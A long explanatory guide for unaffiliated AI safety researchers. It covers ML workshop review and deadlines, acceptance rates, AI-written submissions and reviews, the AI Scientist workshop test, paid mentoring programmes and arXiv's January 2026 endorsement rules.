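NeurIPS threatened to withhold free tickets from workshops that missed its 29 September decision deadline, and to cancel those whose organisers then stopped responding. ICML's 15 May deadline seems to have been looser in practice, since the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop scheduled its decisions for 22 May and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop for 12 June.

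### How main-track review differs

Workshop authors often can't answer their reviewers before the decision, as main-track authors can. Actionable Interpretability announced that it would have no rebuttal phase. The ICLR 2026 workshop and the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop didn't schedule one either, and took 26 and 14 days, respectively, to reach decisions.

An author's reply can change the outcome if a reviewer has misunderstood something. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the probe failed because the Turkish translations were bad. In the main track, the author can point out that a native speaker checked a sample, or can check more prompts and report the result. Without a rebuttal phase the author can't respond, so a workshop author has to answer the most likely objections in the paper itself.

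Main-track review takes much longer. The 2026 schedule for the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track, which follows the main-track dates, gave reviewers from 29 May to 25 June and set aside time in July for emergency reviews. Area chairs had until 22 July to write a first summary telling authors which objections mattered most. Authors then had five days to respond.

NeurIPS let authors respond to each review in up to 10,000 characters. They could include new results but couldn't upload a revised paper. Authors, reviewers and the area chair discussed the responses for a week, then the reviewers and area chair continued in private for another week. An area chair who wants to overrule a unanimous panel needs to write a justification as thorough as a full review.

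Main-track reviewers also fill in a more detailed form than workshops usually describe in their calls. They rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, give an overall score from 1 to 6, and state their confidence. Authors must also include a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics, which the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop didn't require.

### Registration, travel and visas

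After acceptance, the author prepares a final version and usually a poster. The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop scheduled one 90-minute poster session, combined with coffee. The ICLR 2026 workshop had two one-hour poster sessions and also selected 20 papers for short talks, which shared 40 minutes, or about two minutes each.

Whether an author has to attend depends on the venue. NeurIPS may revoke a main-track acceptance if nobody registers and presents the paper in person. Zamzmi and colleagues describe workshops as in-person events and expect invited speakers to come, but they set no comparable penalty for workshop authors who don't attend. ICML (2026) didn't require attendance even for main-conference publication, as long as one author bought at least a virtual registration. ICML also asks workshop organisers to put their content online and run virtual poster sessions for people who can't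 travel. At least one safety workshop accepted some papers as virtual posters in 2026. Someone who can't afford the trip may want to ask the organisers about remote presentation before submitting.

People who attend mainly pay for registration, flights, accommodation and sometimes a visa. A separate workshop ticket can make registration cheaper. ICLR sold one-day workshop passes in 2026, and in 2024 people could attend the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop without registering for the main ICML conference.

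NeurIPS 2026 takes place in three cities, with 48 workshops in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. Under rules NeurIPS (2026) published in August, each accepted workshop paper gets one reserved registration for the city hosting that workshop. The reservation takes effect only once the organisers enter the paper in the conference system, which they must do by a set deadline. Other co-authors compete with the general public for tickets. Public sales for Sydney and Atlanta opened on 3 September, almost four weeks before workshops had to announce their decisions. An author who bought a ticket early and then had a paper accepted in another city would need to change plans, so it helps to check a workshop's location before submitting.

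Late decisions are even harder on authors who need a visa. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop notified accepted authors on 12 June 2026, four weeks before the meeting in Seoul. ICML told people who needed a visa to register, and therefore pay, before requesting an invitation letter. Full refunds ended on 15 June, three days after the workshop's decisions, although ICML offered a later cancellation date to people who had applied for a visa in time. The ICLR 2026 workshop gave authors longer, announcing decisions on 28 February for a meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 27 April. ICLR promised refunds to people who applied for a visa before 14 March and were refused or got no answer.

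Much of the financial help is for students or invited speakers:

- NeurIPS lets each main-track paper nominate one student author for financial aid, in return for volunteering.
- ICML gives each workshop five free registrations, which organisers usually pass on to their main speakers, and it doesn't fund speakers' travel.
- ICLR offers its student rate to full-time students and to anyone who was a student when they submitted an accepted paper, including a workshop paper. A recent graduate can therefore qualify.
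- ICML refunds the registration of volunteers who complete two shifts of about four hours each, but doesn't provide a hotel room.
- NeurIPS offers registered attendees free childcare while places last.

Volunteering is the most promising of these options for an unaffiliated researcher who isn't a student. It can cover registration, but the flight and hotel will probably cost more.

### Submitting the same work elsewhere

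Most safety workshops are non-archival, so an author can sometimes have the same paper under review at a workshop and a conference at once. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted papers under review at NeurIPS, and its 2026 deadline came two days after the NeurIPS deadline for full papers. The Turkish probe paper could have gone to both in the same week. Workshop decisions were due on 12 June, and NeurIPS released its reviews on 22 July. If the workshop reviewers had asked for a second model or a third language, the author would have had almost six weeks to run the experiment and could have reported the results in the NeurIPS response.

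Submitting to a workshop before an archival venue is usually better. The ICLR 2026 workshop rejected papers without review if an archival venue had already accepted them. The Actionable Interpretability workshop had a separate track for papers already accepted at ICML, but it did not review them again, so their authors gained an audience but no new feedback.

NeurIPS does not let authors submit a paper to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it. It also treats any other archival submission that shares authors with the paper as prior work, and may reject both papers if publishing one would leave too little new in the other.

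Publishing in a workshop's proceedings can make it harder to publish the work again at a conference. BlackboxNLP's organizers allow dual submission to its archival track but tell authors to check the other venue's rules. A short paper there gives the author a formal publication sooner, but a later NeurIPS version would need substantial new results. A non-archival option is usually better for someone who plans to expand the work.

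A four-page workshop paper usually needs more experiments to justify nine pages, and the workshop reviews are a good guide to which ones. The author then anonymises the longer version and submits it as a new paper. A non-archival workshop paper is unlikely to be an obstacle to journal publication, but journals set their own policies on earlier versions, so the author should check the rules and tell the editor about the workshop paper.

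## How hard is it to get into a safety workshop, and what does acceptance show?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has an unusually good public record for a safety workshop, because its programme chairs analysed their own submissions. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) counts 143 submissions for the first edition at ICML 2024, 320 for the second at NeurIPS 2025, and 801 for the third at ICML 2026. The last increase took seven months. After two more doublings, the workshop would receive about as many submissions as the ICLR conference did in 2022.

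### Two acceptance rates for one workshop

Some public comments put the 2026 acceptance rate at under 25%, and others put it at 44%. Virtual posters probably explain the difference. The workshop had room in Seoul for roughly 200 posters, or 25% of the 801 submissions. The chairs didn't want to reject papers for lack of space when area chairs had judged them good enough, so they accepted those papers as virtual posters. If the overall rate was 44%, the workshop accepted about 350 papers, some 150 of them virtual. This is an inference, because Arditi and colleagues don't publish the number of acceptances.

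A virtual poster therefore met the workshop's quality bar. An in-person place presumably meant that the paper ranked higher, although the chairs don't describe how they filled the 200 places. Attending in person also lets the author meet people who work on the same problems. Over 600 people attended the NeurIPS 2025 edition, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. An independent researcher who couldn't have paid for a flight to Seoul anyway can get the credential cheaply with a virtual poster, but won't make the contacts that come with attending.

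### AI-written submissions

The chairs read hundreds of abstracts, and often couldn't tell what a paper was claiming even after three readings. To find out how much of the text came from language models, they ran every submission and review through Pangram, a commercial detector, whose chief executive gave them free access. They divided each paper into chunks and flagged those that scored above 0.75. Pangram only measures writing style, so it may flag a paper that reports careful experiments by someone who needed help with English, and miss one that reports experiments an AI agent ran unsupervised.

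Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as its best, had less than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written. Rejected papers contained the most AI-written text, and heavily AI-written papers had a much lower acceptance rate than papers that read as human-written. Reviewers may have marked some of the AI-heavy papers down for style alone, but if specialists couldn't follow the abstracts, many of the papers were probably bad.

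The chairs used Pangram to flag suspicious abstracts and a second program to look for invented references, then one of them read every flagged paper. They rejected 59 of the 801 papers (about 7%) before review, for incomprehensible abstracts or flagrant fabrication of citations. AI-written text was not itself grounds for rejection at this stage, so using a model to polish the English was unlikely to get a paper rejected if its abstract made sense and its references existed.

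Solo papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026 and account for roughly a quarter of the workshop's growth. The share of papers whose first author led more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both kinds of paper contained more AI-written text than average.

Arditi and colleagues don't break submissions down by affiliation, so their analysis can't show whether unaffiliated authors do worse. Solo authorship is a poor proxy for being unaffiliated, since plenty of academics write alone, though independent researchers are more likely than most to have no co-authors. Employers, unlike double-blind reviewers, can see how many people wrote a paper, and an employer who knows these figures may be warier of a solo workshop paper than they would have been in 2024.

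Some venues are changing their rules in response. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that saw single-author submissions rise 13-fold in a year, has introduced annual quotas. Someone who submits only solo papers there may submit two a year, or four if they also review for the journal. Arditi and colleagues suggest publishing author names for every submission after review, including rejected ones, as ICLR already does for its main conference. A beginner's failed first attempt would then stay on the public record.

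### Comparing acceptance rates

*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* reports that the NeurIPS 2025 main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.52%. Figures for other safety workshops are scarce. TRUST-AI, a European workshop on trustworthy AI, accepted 45 of 60 submissions in 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives acceptance rates for the ICLR 2025 main track and for one of its workshops, I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), which covers the failures of deep learning in general. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) says workshops usually accept 60–80% of submissions.

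| Venue | Submissions | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 main track | 21,575 | 24.52% |
| ICLR 2025 main track | Not given | 32% |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop 2026, in-person places only | 801 | About 25% |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop 2026, with virtual posters | 801 | 44%, from public comments |
| ICBINB workshop, ICLR 2025 | 43 | 70% |
| TRUST-AI 2025 | 60 | 75% |

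An in-person place at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop and a place in the NeurIPS main track have almost the same acceptance rate, but different papers compete for them, so they aren't equally hard to get. Most people who submit nine pages to NeurIPS believe the work is finished, while the workshop invited work at any stage and received many papers that their own authors may barely have read. The workshop also allowed submissions that were under review at NeurIPS, so some beginners were competing with experienced teams. A careful researcher with one clear result probably had a better than 44% chance of acceptance at the workshop, but less than a 24.52% chance at NeurIPS if it was their first paper.

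The number of in-person places also depended on the size of the room. If 1,600 people had submitted, the in-person rate would have fallen to about 12% without any stricter standard. By contrast, the chairs of the NeurIPS main track say space played a negligible part in 2025 and they accepted well under the number of papers the venue could hold.

Workshops have to compete for a place at a conference, which people sometimes mistake for selectivity about papers. ICML 2026 accepted 44 of 247 workshop proposals, as Neu and Paquette report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, and ICLR accepted 40 of 135 valid ones. Neu and Paquette judged proposals on criteria including confirmed speakers, a feasible schedule and the organisers' roles, and they thought that about 70 would have made great workshops. Being selected is a good sign for the workshop, but its organisers can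 still accept three-quarters of the papers they receive.

### An invented example

Acceptance rates are a poor guide to what acceptance shows, even when workshops receive identical pools of submissions. As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose that three workshops each receive 1,000 submissions, of which 300 are sound, meaning that the evidence supports the claims.

| What reviewers accept | Accepted papers | Acceptance rate | Share of accepted papers that are sound |
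|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of sound papers, 50% of the rest | 240 sound, 350 others | 59% | 41% |
| 60% of sound papers, 10% of the rest | 180 sound, 70 others | 25% | 72% |
| 25% of both | 75 sound, 175 others | 25% | 30% |

A reader who knows nothing else about a submission should give it a 30% chance of being sound. Acceptance by the lenient workshop raises that to 41%. The other two workshops both accept a quarter of their submissions, so they would look equally prestigious on a CV. But acceptance at one raises the chance to 72%, while acceptance at the other leaves it at 30%, which is no better than choosing papers at random.

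How much acceptance shows depends on the ratio between the two percentages in the first column, as it did with the shares of good and weaker applicants who hold a credential. The ratio is 1.6 for the lenient workshop, 6 for the one with discerning reviewers, and 1 for the lottery.

The acceptance rate can also fall while the accepted papers get worse. Suppose careless AI-written papers flood the workshop with discerning reviewers until only 15% of submissions are sound. If the reviewers stay as careful as before, they accept 90 sound papers and 85 unsound ones out of every 1,000 submissions. The acceptance rate drops from 25% to 17.5%, so the workshop looks more selective, but only 51% of the accepted papers are sound, down from 72%. Something similar may have happened at real workshops in 2026, although reviewers who rejected AI-written papers unusually often will have limited the damage.

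To apply this calculation to a real workshop, an employer would need to know how often the workshop's reviewers accept unsound papers. Organisers don't publish that rate, and they would have to re-examine the accepted papers to measure it. Tests of whether reviewers agree offer some indirect evidence.

### How far reviewers agree

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested the consistency of its reviewing by sending some main-track submissions to two separate committees. In the 2021 results, which Lu and colleagues reproduce as a benchmark for an AI reviewer, one committee rejected 52% of the papers that the other accepted and accepted 17% of those that the other rejected. The two agreed on only 73% of papers overall, compared with about 62% if each had picked a quarter of the papers at random.

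A paper that one committee accepted had roughly an even chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about one in six for a paper that the first committee rejected. Acceptance was informative, but it depended heavily on who reviewed the paper. Agreement between the committees also doesn't guarantee that they were right, since both could miss the same flaw.

Those results are five years old, and reviewing has probably become noisier since. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and more than twice as many in 2025. The chairs had to recruit more first-time area chairs and relied more on software to match papers with reviewers, because some people had abused the system of bidding for papers. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private.

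Workshop reviewing is unlikely to be more consistent than this, because the schedule is shorter and there is often no rebuttal. One rejection is therefore weak evidence about a paper's quality, and an author who believes in the work has good reason to try another workshop. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of acceptance. If a paper had a 44% chance at each of two workshops, and the decisions were independent, it would have a 69% chance of getting into at least one. Real decisions aren't independent, because a bad paper tends to look bad to everyone, so the true gain is smaller.

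Language models add another source of variation. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's first edition, almost every review appeared human-written. By 2026, the AI-text detector Pangram flagged at least one passage as AI-written in half of the reviews, and every passage in 17%. Heavily AI-written papers received a mean recommendation of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones.

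Arditi and colleagues also compared reviews of the same paper, using 24 heavily AI-written papers that each had at least one AI-written review and one that wasn't. Scores were 1.38 points higher on average in the AI-written reviews. Because the reviews were of the same papers, the gap can't be explained by AI-written reviews going to better papers. But people who hand their reviewing to a model may be more lenient or less interested to begin with, and 24 papers is a small sample.

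*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment on ICML's 2026 main track, in which the conference randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a ban on language models or a more permissive policy. The policy made almost no difference to scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer. However, many reviewers broke the rules. Among those who answered an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted a forbidden use. The experiment also can't show what happens when a model writes the whole review, which is the case that should worry workshop authors.

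### The AI Scientist test

The best-known test of workshop reviewing used AI-generated papers. The AI Scientist uses language models to propose an idea, write and run the code, analyse the results and write the paper. The company Sakana AI built it with academics in Oxford and British Columbia. The team sent three of the system's papers to the ICBINB workshop in 2025, with permission from ICLR and the workshop's organisers. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

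One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand, so the organisers never did their usual final check. Sakana AI acknowledges in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage, but they told the team that they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

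People chose which papers to submit but did not edit the code, results or text. The system produced about forty ideas in two batches. The team picked three, ran each several times and submitted the best paper from each. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor deciding which students' work is ready. They say they wanted to find out whether the system could get any paper through review, and left the success rate for later.

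The accepted paper was about whether a small change to training helps neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways. The system trained networks on simple arithmetic expressions and penalized them when their internal representations changed sharply from one symbol to the next. The penalty didn't help and sometimes did harm, which suited a workshop about ideas that fail.

Yamada and colleagues then reviewed the paper themselves and found several flaws. The worst was in the code, where about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, so a network could have answered many of the test questions from memory. That test can't properly measure how well the network handles new combinations, which was the point of the paper. One caption also misinterpreted a measure of error, and the text contradicted a figure that clearly showed a rival type of network winning. The paper credited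 the LSTM, the network design it used, to a 2016 textbook instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper.

The description of the penalty was also ambiguous. Yamada and colleagues worried that readers would think it acted on the network's hidden states, when it acted on the representations of the input symbols. In one of the two published reviews, the reviewer made this mistake, gave the paper a 7 and claimed to be confident. The other reviewer gave it a 6 and ticked the box for having quite likely missed central parts of the paper. Neither mentioned the overlapping data, though both made sensible criticisms, asking for more kinds of task or network, or for a better explanation of why the penalty should work.

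Despite the flaws, Yamada and colleagues considered the paper a borderline accept for a workshop, though not good enough for the main conference. They were judging their own system, but their verdict fits the purpose of a workshop. ICBINB accepted 70% of its submissions, and reviewers who are asked whether preliminary work deserves discussion have little reason to audit its code. A human beginner could have made the same mistake with the data and still been accepted. The case shows that a paper can get good scores from three reviewers despite a serious error in its main experiment, but one hand-picked paper can't show how often that happens, so it doesn't provide a number for the invented table.

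Organisers' aims can matter more than reviewers' scores. Another group submitted partly AI-generated papers to an ICLR 2025 track for very short papers. According to Sakana AI, the reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the organisers accepted the papers because the track was meant to be inclusive.

Main-track reviewers have also missed errors. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, covered a report that accepted NeurIPS papers contained more than 100 citations invented by AI.

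### What stronger systems change

The version of The AI Scientist that passed review is from early 2025, and newer systems do much better. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google research agent that beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 problems drawn from recent papers. Two AI reviewers rated the agent's papers above the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025.

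*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested research agents with one of the same AI reviewers and concluded that the reviewer's scores can't be trusted on their own, and that reviewing a paper together with its code and data exposes failures. Nam and colleagues did check the code and data. They re-ran the code to confirm every reported number, compared the written method with the program line by line, and found no invented references among 1,814.

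Reviewers can therefore no longer rely on careless mistakes to identify machine-written papers. The low acceptance rate for AI-written papers at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop shows that reviewers still catch careless use of a model, but it is little evidence of whether they would catch an author who runs a strong agent and then rewrites the text.

If AI systems become good enough to produce sound research, workshop acceptance may remain decent evidence that a paper is sound but become much weaker evidence of the applicant's ability, because the applicant may have designed every experiment or only typed one prompt. Lu and colleagues list artificially inflated research credentials among the risks of their own system.

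An editor can still find out whether someone did the work by asking about it. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that some people who submitted suspected AI-written papers to TMLR couldn't answer an editor's basic questions, such as what problem the paper addresses, what a particular symbol stands for, and which part of the text supports a conclusion in the abstract. Anyone who did the work could answer these without preparing. Workshop reviewers hardly ever get to ask such questions before the decision.

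### Paid mentoring

A company can also help a beginner get a workshop paper. Algoverse charges students for twelve weeks of online research with a mentor, in teams of three or four. Algoverse (2025) announced that 230 of its students had 60 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, up from seven papers the year before. The company called these NeurIPS papers, but its list groups them by workshop. Eight were at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, and two of those were spotlights, so at least some of the work impressed specialists.

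The Guardian covered Algoverse critically, and its founder, Kevin Zhu, replied to similar concerns in a LessWrong discussion. Zhu said that tuition pays for mentoring and computing, that many students have no realistic way into a university lab, and that the company offers substantial financial aid. Algoverse also runs a separate AI safety fellowship, which is free for participants because philanthropic funders pay for it. Zhu agreed that workshop quality was a problem across the field, but he called Algoverse's papers a "rounding error" and said they had to meet the same standard as everyone else's. A critic in the discussion counted Zhu as a co-author on 10 of the 223 papers at one NeurIPS 2025 workshop. If that count is right, his share of that workshop's papers was 4.5%, which is more than a rounding error.

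Zhu is right about the bar, because double-blind reviewers don't know who paid for mentoring. Acceptance therefore shows as much about an Algoverse paper as about any other. Borderless' *Algoverse AI Research Program*, a third-party listing, gives an acceptance rate of 68–73% for past cohorts. That is about the usual rate for workshops, so it doesn't show that mentoring improves a paper's chances. But many of the authors are beginners, some still at school, and an average result may be a good one for them.

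Acceptance shows less about each student. A team of four shares the paper, and the mentor may have supplied the idea or fixed the analysis. The same is true of papers from SPAR and MATS, which charge nothing. The number of acceptances can also mislead, because several papers on Algoverse's list appear under two workshops. A student who contributed a quarter of one paper could truthfully list two NeurIPS workshop acceptances on a CV. Employers would learn more if applicants listed each paper once and said in a sentence which experiments they ran.

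## How does someone without an institution get endorsed on arXiv?

arXiv requires most people who submit to a subject area for the first time to find an established author who will vouch for them. Workshops don't, since anyone with an OpenReview account can submit a paper. The researcher with the Turkish probe could therefore have sent the paper to a workshop by 8 May 2026 without knowing anyone in the field, but would have needed somebody's help to post the same PDF on arXiv.

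An endorsement applies to the person, so a researcher needs only one for each endorsement domain, the group of categories where it is valid. Most of arXiv's top-level subjects are single domains, with physics as the main exception. One endorsement in computer science should therefore cover machine learning, artificial intelligence and computational linguistics, but not the separate machine-learning category under statistics.

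### The procedure

The author registers, starts a submission and picks a category. The Turkish probe would fit under machine learning or under computation and language. If arXiv requires an endorsement, it then sends the author an email to forward to a prospective endorser, with a link and a six-character code. It makes sense to start the submission a few weeks before the paper has to be public, because endorsers can't act without the code.

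arXiv recommends asking someone you know personally who also knows the subject. For people who don't know anyone suitable, *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's guide for mathematicians, has the clearest instructions, and most of them apply to computer science too:

1. Look up the recent arXiv papers that your own paper cites.
2. On each abstract page, click the link at the bottom labelled "Which of these authors are endorsers?"
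3. Find an email address under "Submission history".
4. Forward the request email, with a copy of the paper or a link to a scholarly profile if you are comfortable sharing them.

The address in step 3 belongs to whoever submitted the paper. If a different co-author is eligible to endorse, the next place to look for their address is usually the first page of the PDF.

The endorser enters the code in a form and votes for or against the author. One positive vote is enough. arXiv asks people who decide against an author to submit a negative vote, but those who would rather abstain can ignore the request. arXiv doesn't tell the author how anyone voted, so an author who hears nothing can't tell whether the endorser voted no, abstained or never opened the email.

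An eligible endorser must have enough papers in the domain, posted between three months and five years ago. For a request made on 1 May 2026, arXiv would count papers from May 2021 to the end of January 2026, so a researcher who first posted in March 2026 wouldn't qualify yet, nor would one who stopped publishing in 2020. Endorsers must also have an active endorsement in the area themselves and have registered as authors of those papers, which co-authors often neglect to do.

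arXiv sets the number of papers separately for each subject, at a level that anyone active in a field for a few years should reach. In past years its request emails for computer science gave the number as three, in any of the subject's categories. arXiv could change that, so the link on the abstract page is a safer guide than any published figure.

Endorsers have to do less than reviewers. They should know the author or see the paper, and check that the paper suits the subject area. arXiv doesn't expect them to read it closely or confirm that it is correct. They should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field, or if the work has no connection to current research. Neither problem would normally apply to a careful forum author.

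Employers can't learn much from an endorsement. They can't see who gave it, and later preprints in the same domain don't need a new one. If the endorser knows the researcher's work well, a reference from that person would be far more useful in a job application.

### What changed in January 2026

Until early 2026, arXiv usually endorsed people automatically if they registered with an email address from a known university or research institution, so many newcomers never had to ask anyone for an endorsement. Since 21 January 2026, automatic endorsement has also required an earlier paper in the same domain. Guides that tell first-time authors to register with a university address and submit are out of date.

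According to *Math Endorsement*, to qualify for endorsement in mathematics, an author must have claimed ownership of a paper that a co-author submitted and must have an institutional address. Someone who registered with a personal address has to switch to an institutional one, which an independent researcher can't do. A company address probably won't help, because arXiv gives automatic endorsement mainly to people at academic institutions and research facilities.

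| Author | Before 21 January 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| At a university, no papers on arXiv | Usually automatic | Needs a personal endorser |
| At a university, co-author of a paper in the domain | Usually automatic | Automatic once they have claimed the paper |
| Unaffiliated, no papers on arXiv | Generally needed a personal endorser | Needs a personal endorser |
| Unaffiliated, co-author of a paper in the domain | Generally needed a personal endorser | Probably still needs one |
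| Anyone who has already submitted in the domain | No new endorsement | No new endorsement |

The rule change therefore hurt university newcomers most. Under the old rule, a first-year undergraduate with a university address could often post without an endorser. Now they have to find one, as an engineer with ten years' experience and a Gmail account already did.

Unaffiliated authors may still be worse off because more people are now asking the same endorsers, though the effect is probably smaller than it sounds. A PhD student can follow arXiv's advice and ask a supervisor, who probably wasn't endorsing strangers anyway. The extra competition comes from people at universities who have no supervisor active in the field, such as an undergraduate at a college with no machine-learning group. They will write to the authors they cite, who in a field as small as AI alignment are often the same people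 an independent researcher would ask.

### Finding an endorser

A mentor is usually the best person to ask, because they already know the work and can endorse in a few minutes. Many independent researchers find one through a training programme. However, mentors at companies or nonprofits may have published too few papers in the domain, or published them too recently, to qualify as endorsers. Some have enough papers but never claimed them on arXiv. A mentor who has a paper's password can claim it immediately, and one who doesn't can ask arXiv to add them as an owner.

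A newcomer without a mentor would naturally ask an author whose work the paper extends. For the Turkish probe, that might be whoever first published the English version of the method. This person can judge from a page or two whether the newcomer understands the field, and has some reason to be interested. But they may be busy, or may dislike the finding that their probe fails in Turkish. It helps to check whether each co-author is eligible to endorse, because a less well-known co-author may have more time.

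Anyone who has commented on the forum post and publishes on arXiv is also worth asking. They have already read the argument and, unlike a stranger who receives only a PDF, may have seen the author respond sensibly to criticism. This is one of the few ways a forum post directly helps its author get a paper onto arXiv.

Endorsers are harder to find for conceptual papers. Their references may mostly be forum posts and books, which have no arXiv abstract page and so no link to eligible endorsers. Some of the people best able to judge a paper on agent foundations may have posted little or nothing on arXiv in the past five years. The author may have to look for endorsers in a neighbouring field, such as decision theory or multi-agent learning, where researchers are less likely to recognise the problem.

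The third route is to work with a co-author who is already endorsed and can submit the paper. The newcomer needs no endorsement for that paper and can then claim authorship of it. In mathematics, a claimed paper without an institutional address doesn't lead to automatic endorsement, and the same is probably true in computer science. A later solo paper would therefore still need an endorser, and the co-author may be the obvious person to ask.

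Relying on a co-author to submit the paper only works if they contributed to the research. Adding a professor's name just to get a paper onto arXiv would misrepresent who did the work, and employers might give the professor most of the credit. Asking a friend to submit it on the researcher's behalf doesn't work either, because arXiv tells endorsers to support only people submitting their own work. Since January 2026, a university co-author who is new to arXiv may also need an endorser.

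Endorsers differ in what they want from strangers. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, publishes his conditions in *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol*. He says he gets many requests, and more since generative AI arrived. Applicants must send him a LinkedIn profile with a verified-identity badge, a complete draft of the paper, and its subject area. He skims the draft and runs it through an automated AI review before deciding.

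These conditions are clear and most serious researchers could meet them in a day, but they go beyond what arXiv asks. The LinkedIn requirement excludes people who write under a pseudonym, as many forum authors do, unless they reveal their identity to the endorser. The AI review may also be least reliable for heavily AI-written papers, the ones Monperrus most needs it to screen, since AI-written reviews at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop were more generous to such papers. It may still work well enough for Monperrus, who uses it only to catch papers that clearly aren't ready.

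Other researchers don't consider requests from strangers. One astronomer, who gets many of them, declines them all as a policy. So getting no reply doesn't necessarily mean that the endorser disliked the paper.

arXiv calls it inappropriate to send the same email to many people or to ask the same person repeatedly. Mass emails also work badly because endorsers are supposed to know the author or look at the paper, and a generic request gives them no reason to spend time on either. Some may respond with a negative vote. It is better to send a short personal message that names the endorser's paper, states the new result in a sentence and attaches the draft.

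Asking people one at a time can be slow. Suppose, for illustration, that each stranger has a 10% chance of agreeing and the researcher waits a week before asking the next. The researcher would have a 41% chance of finding an endorser within five weeks and a 65% chance within ten. If a personal message to a well-chosen author raised the chance of agreement to 30%, the chance of finding an endorser within five weeks would be 83%. Contacting two or three people at once would be faster and shouldn't count as mass emailing.

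arXiv doesn't report how many endorsement requests fail, how long authors wait or how the results differ between university and unaffiliated newcomers, and nobody else seems to have published these figures. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, but doesn't say how many concerned endorsement. Someone with a deadline should assume that finding an endorser could take weeks.

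A researcher can submit the paper to a workshop during that time and, if it is accepted, mention this when writing to endorsers. Someone who had failed to find an endorser in May could have tried again after the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's decisions in June, with evidence that specialists thought the work worth discussing.

### Why arXiv tightened the rule

arXiv has always depended on trust between people who know one another's reputations. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalls that the early users were professional researchers who risked embarrassment if they posted something bad. Moderators still rely on this. A paper by an established author with a clean record usually goes through unless something raises a concern, whereas new authors get a closer look. A first-time author has no record on the site and may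 have little reputation to lose.

Library Learning Space (2026), a site for librarians, summarised the reasons that the late Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chaired arXiv's editorial council, gave for the new rule. He described a growing number of fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated, and said the rule was "mostly to try and discourage very junior, unskilled people" from launching a career by sending arXiv rubbish.

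That explains why arXiv changed the rule for people with university addresses. An address shows that someone has enrolled or been hired somewhere, which is weak evidence that they can do research, and language models have made it easy for any student to produce a plausible paper. Data & Society, a research institute, similarly argues in *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance* that moderators used to be able to treat good prose as a sign of good work, but papers can now be fluent, full of citations and meaningless.

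An endorser who only skims the PDF will have the same difficulty. One who knows the author, or is willing to talk for ten minutes, can ask the kind of basic questions that caught out some TMLR authors. This is the best argument for a system based on personal contact, because a moderator with a minute per paper can't have that conversation. But arXiv doesn't require endorsers to have it either. After looking at the paper, they can endorse someone they have never spoken to.

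It is hard to tell whether the change has worked. Data & Society reported a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025. Boboris puts the figure for September 2026, eight months after the change, at 40,363, an increase of about 55%. But the rule applies only to people new to a subject area, so it couldn't have prevented the sharp rise in submissions per author that Boboris describes. In October, arXiv introduced a submission limit that applies to everyone. To judge the endorsement rule, we would need to know how many first-time authors submitted papers before and after January, and how many of those papers moderators rejected.

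### The fairness dispute

Critics say the system rewards people for who they know. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, mindcrime, supported arXiv's reasons for the January change but was distressed at how much harder it would make a first submission for independent researchers without connections. The commenter thought the change was probably worth it overall, but called that "small comfort" to people looking for an endorser. The formal rule for those people hardly changed, and their main new problem is that more newcomers are also asking for endorsements.

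*Open Letter* (2026) reproduces an exchange between an independent researcher and arXiv's support staff from 11 to 16 January, just before the change. The researcher complained in more detail about the old rule, arguing that it looked neutral but put some groups at a disadvantage. The researcher also asked six questions about how arXiv governs the system, and proposed that people without an endorser submit provisionally, with arXiv holding their papers for internal review. In the same exchange, the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation.

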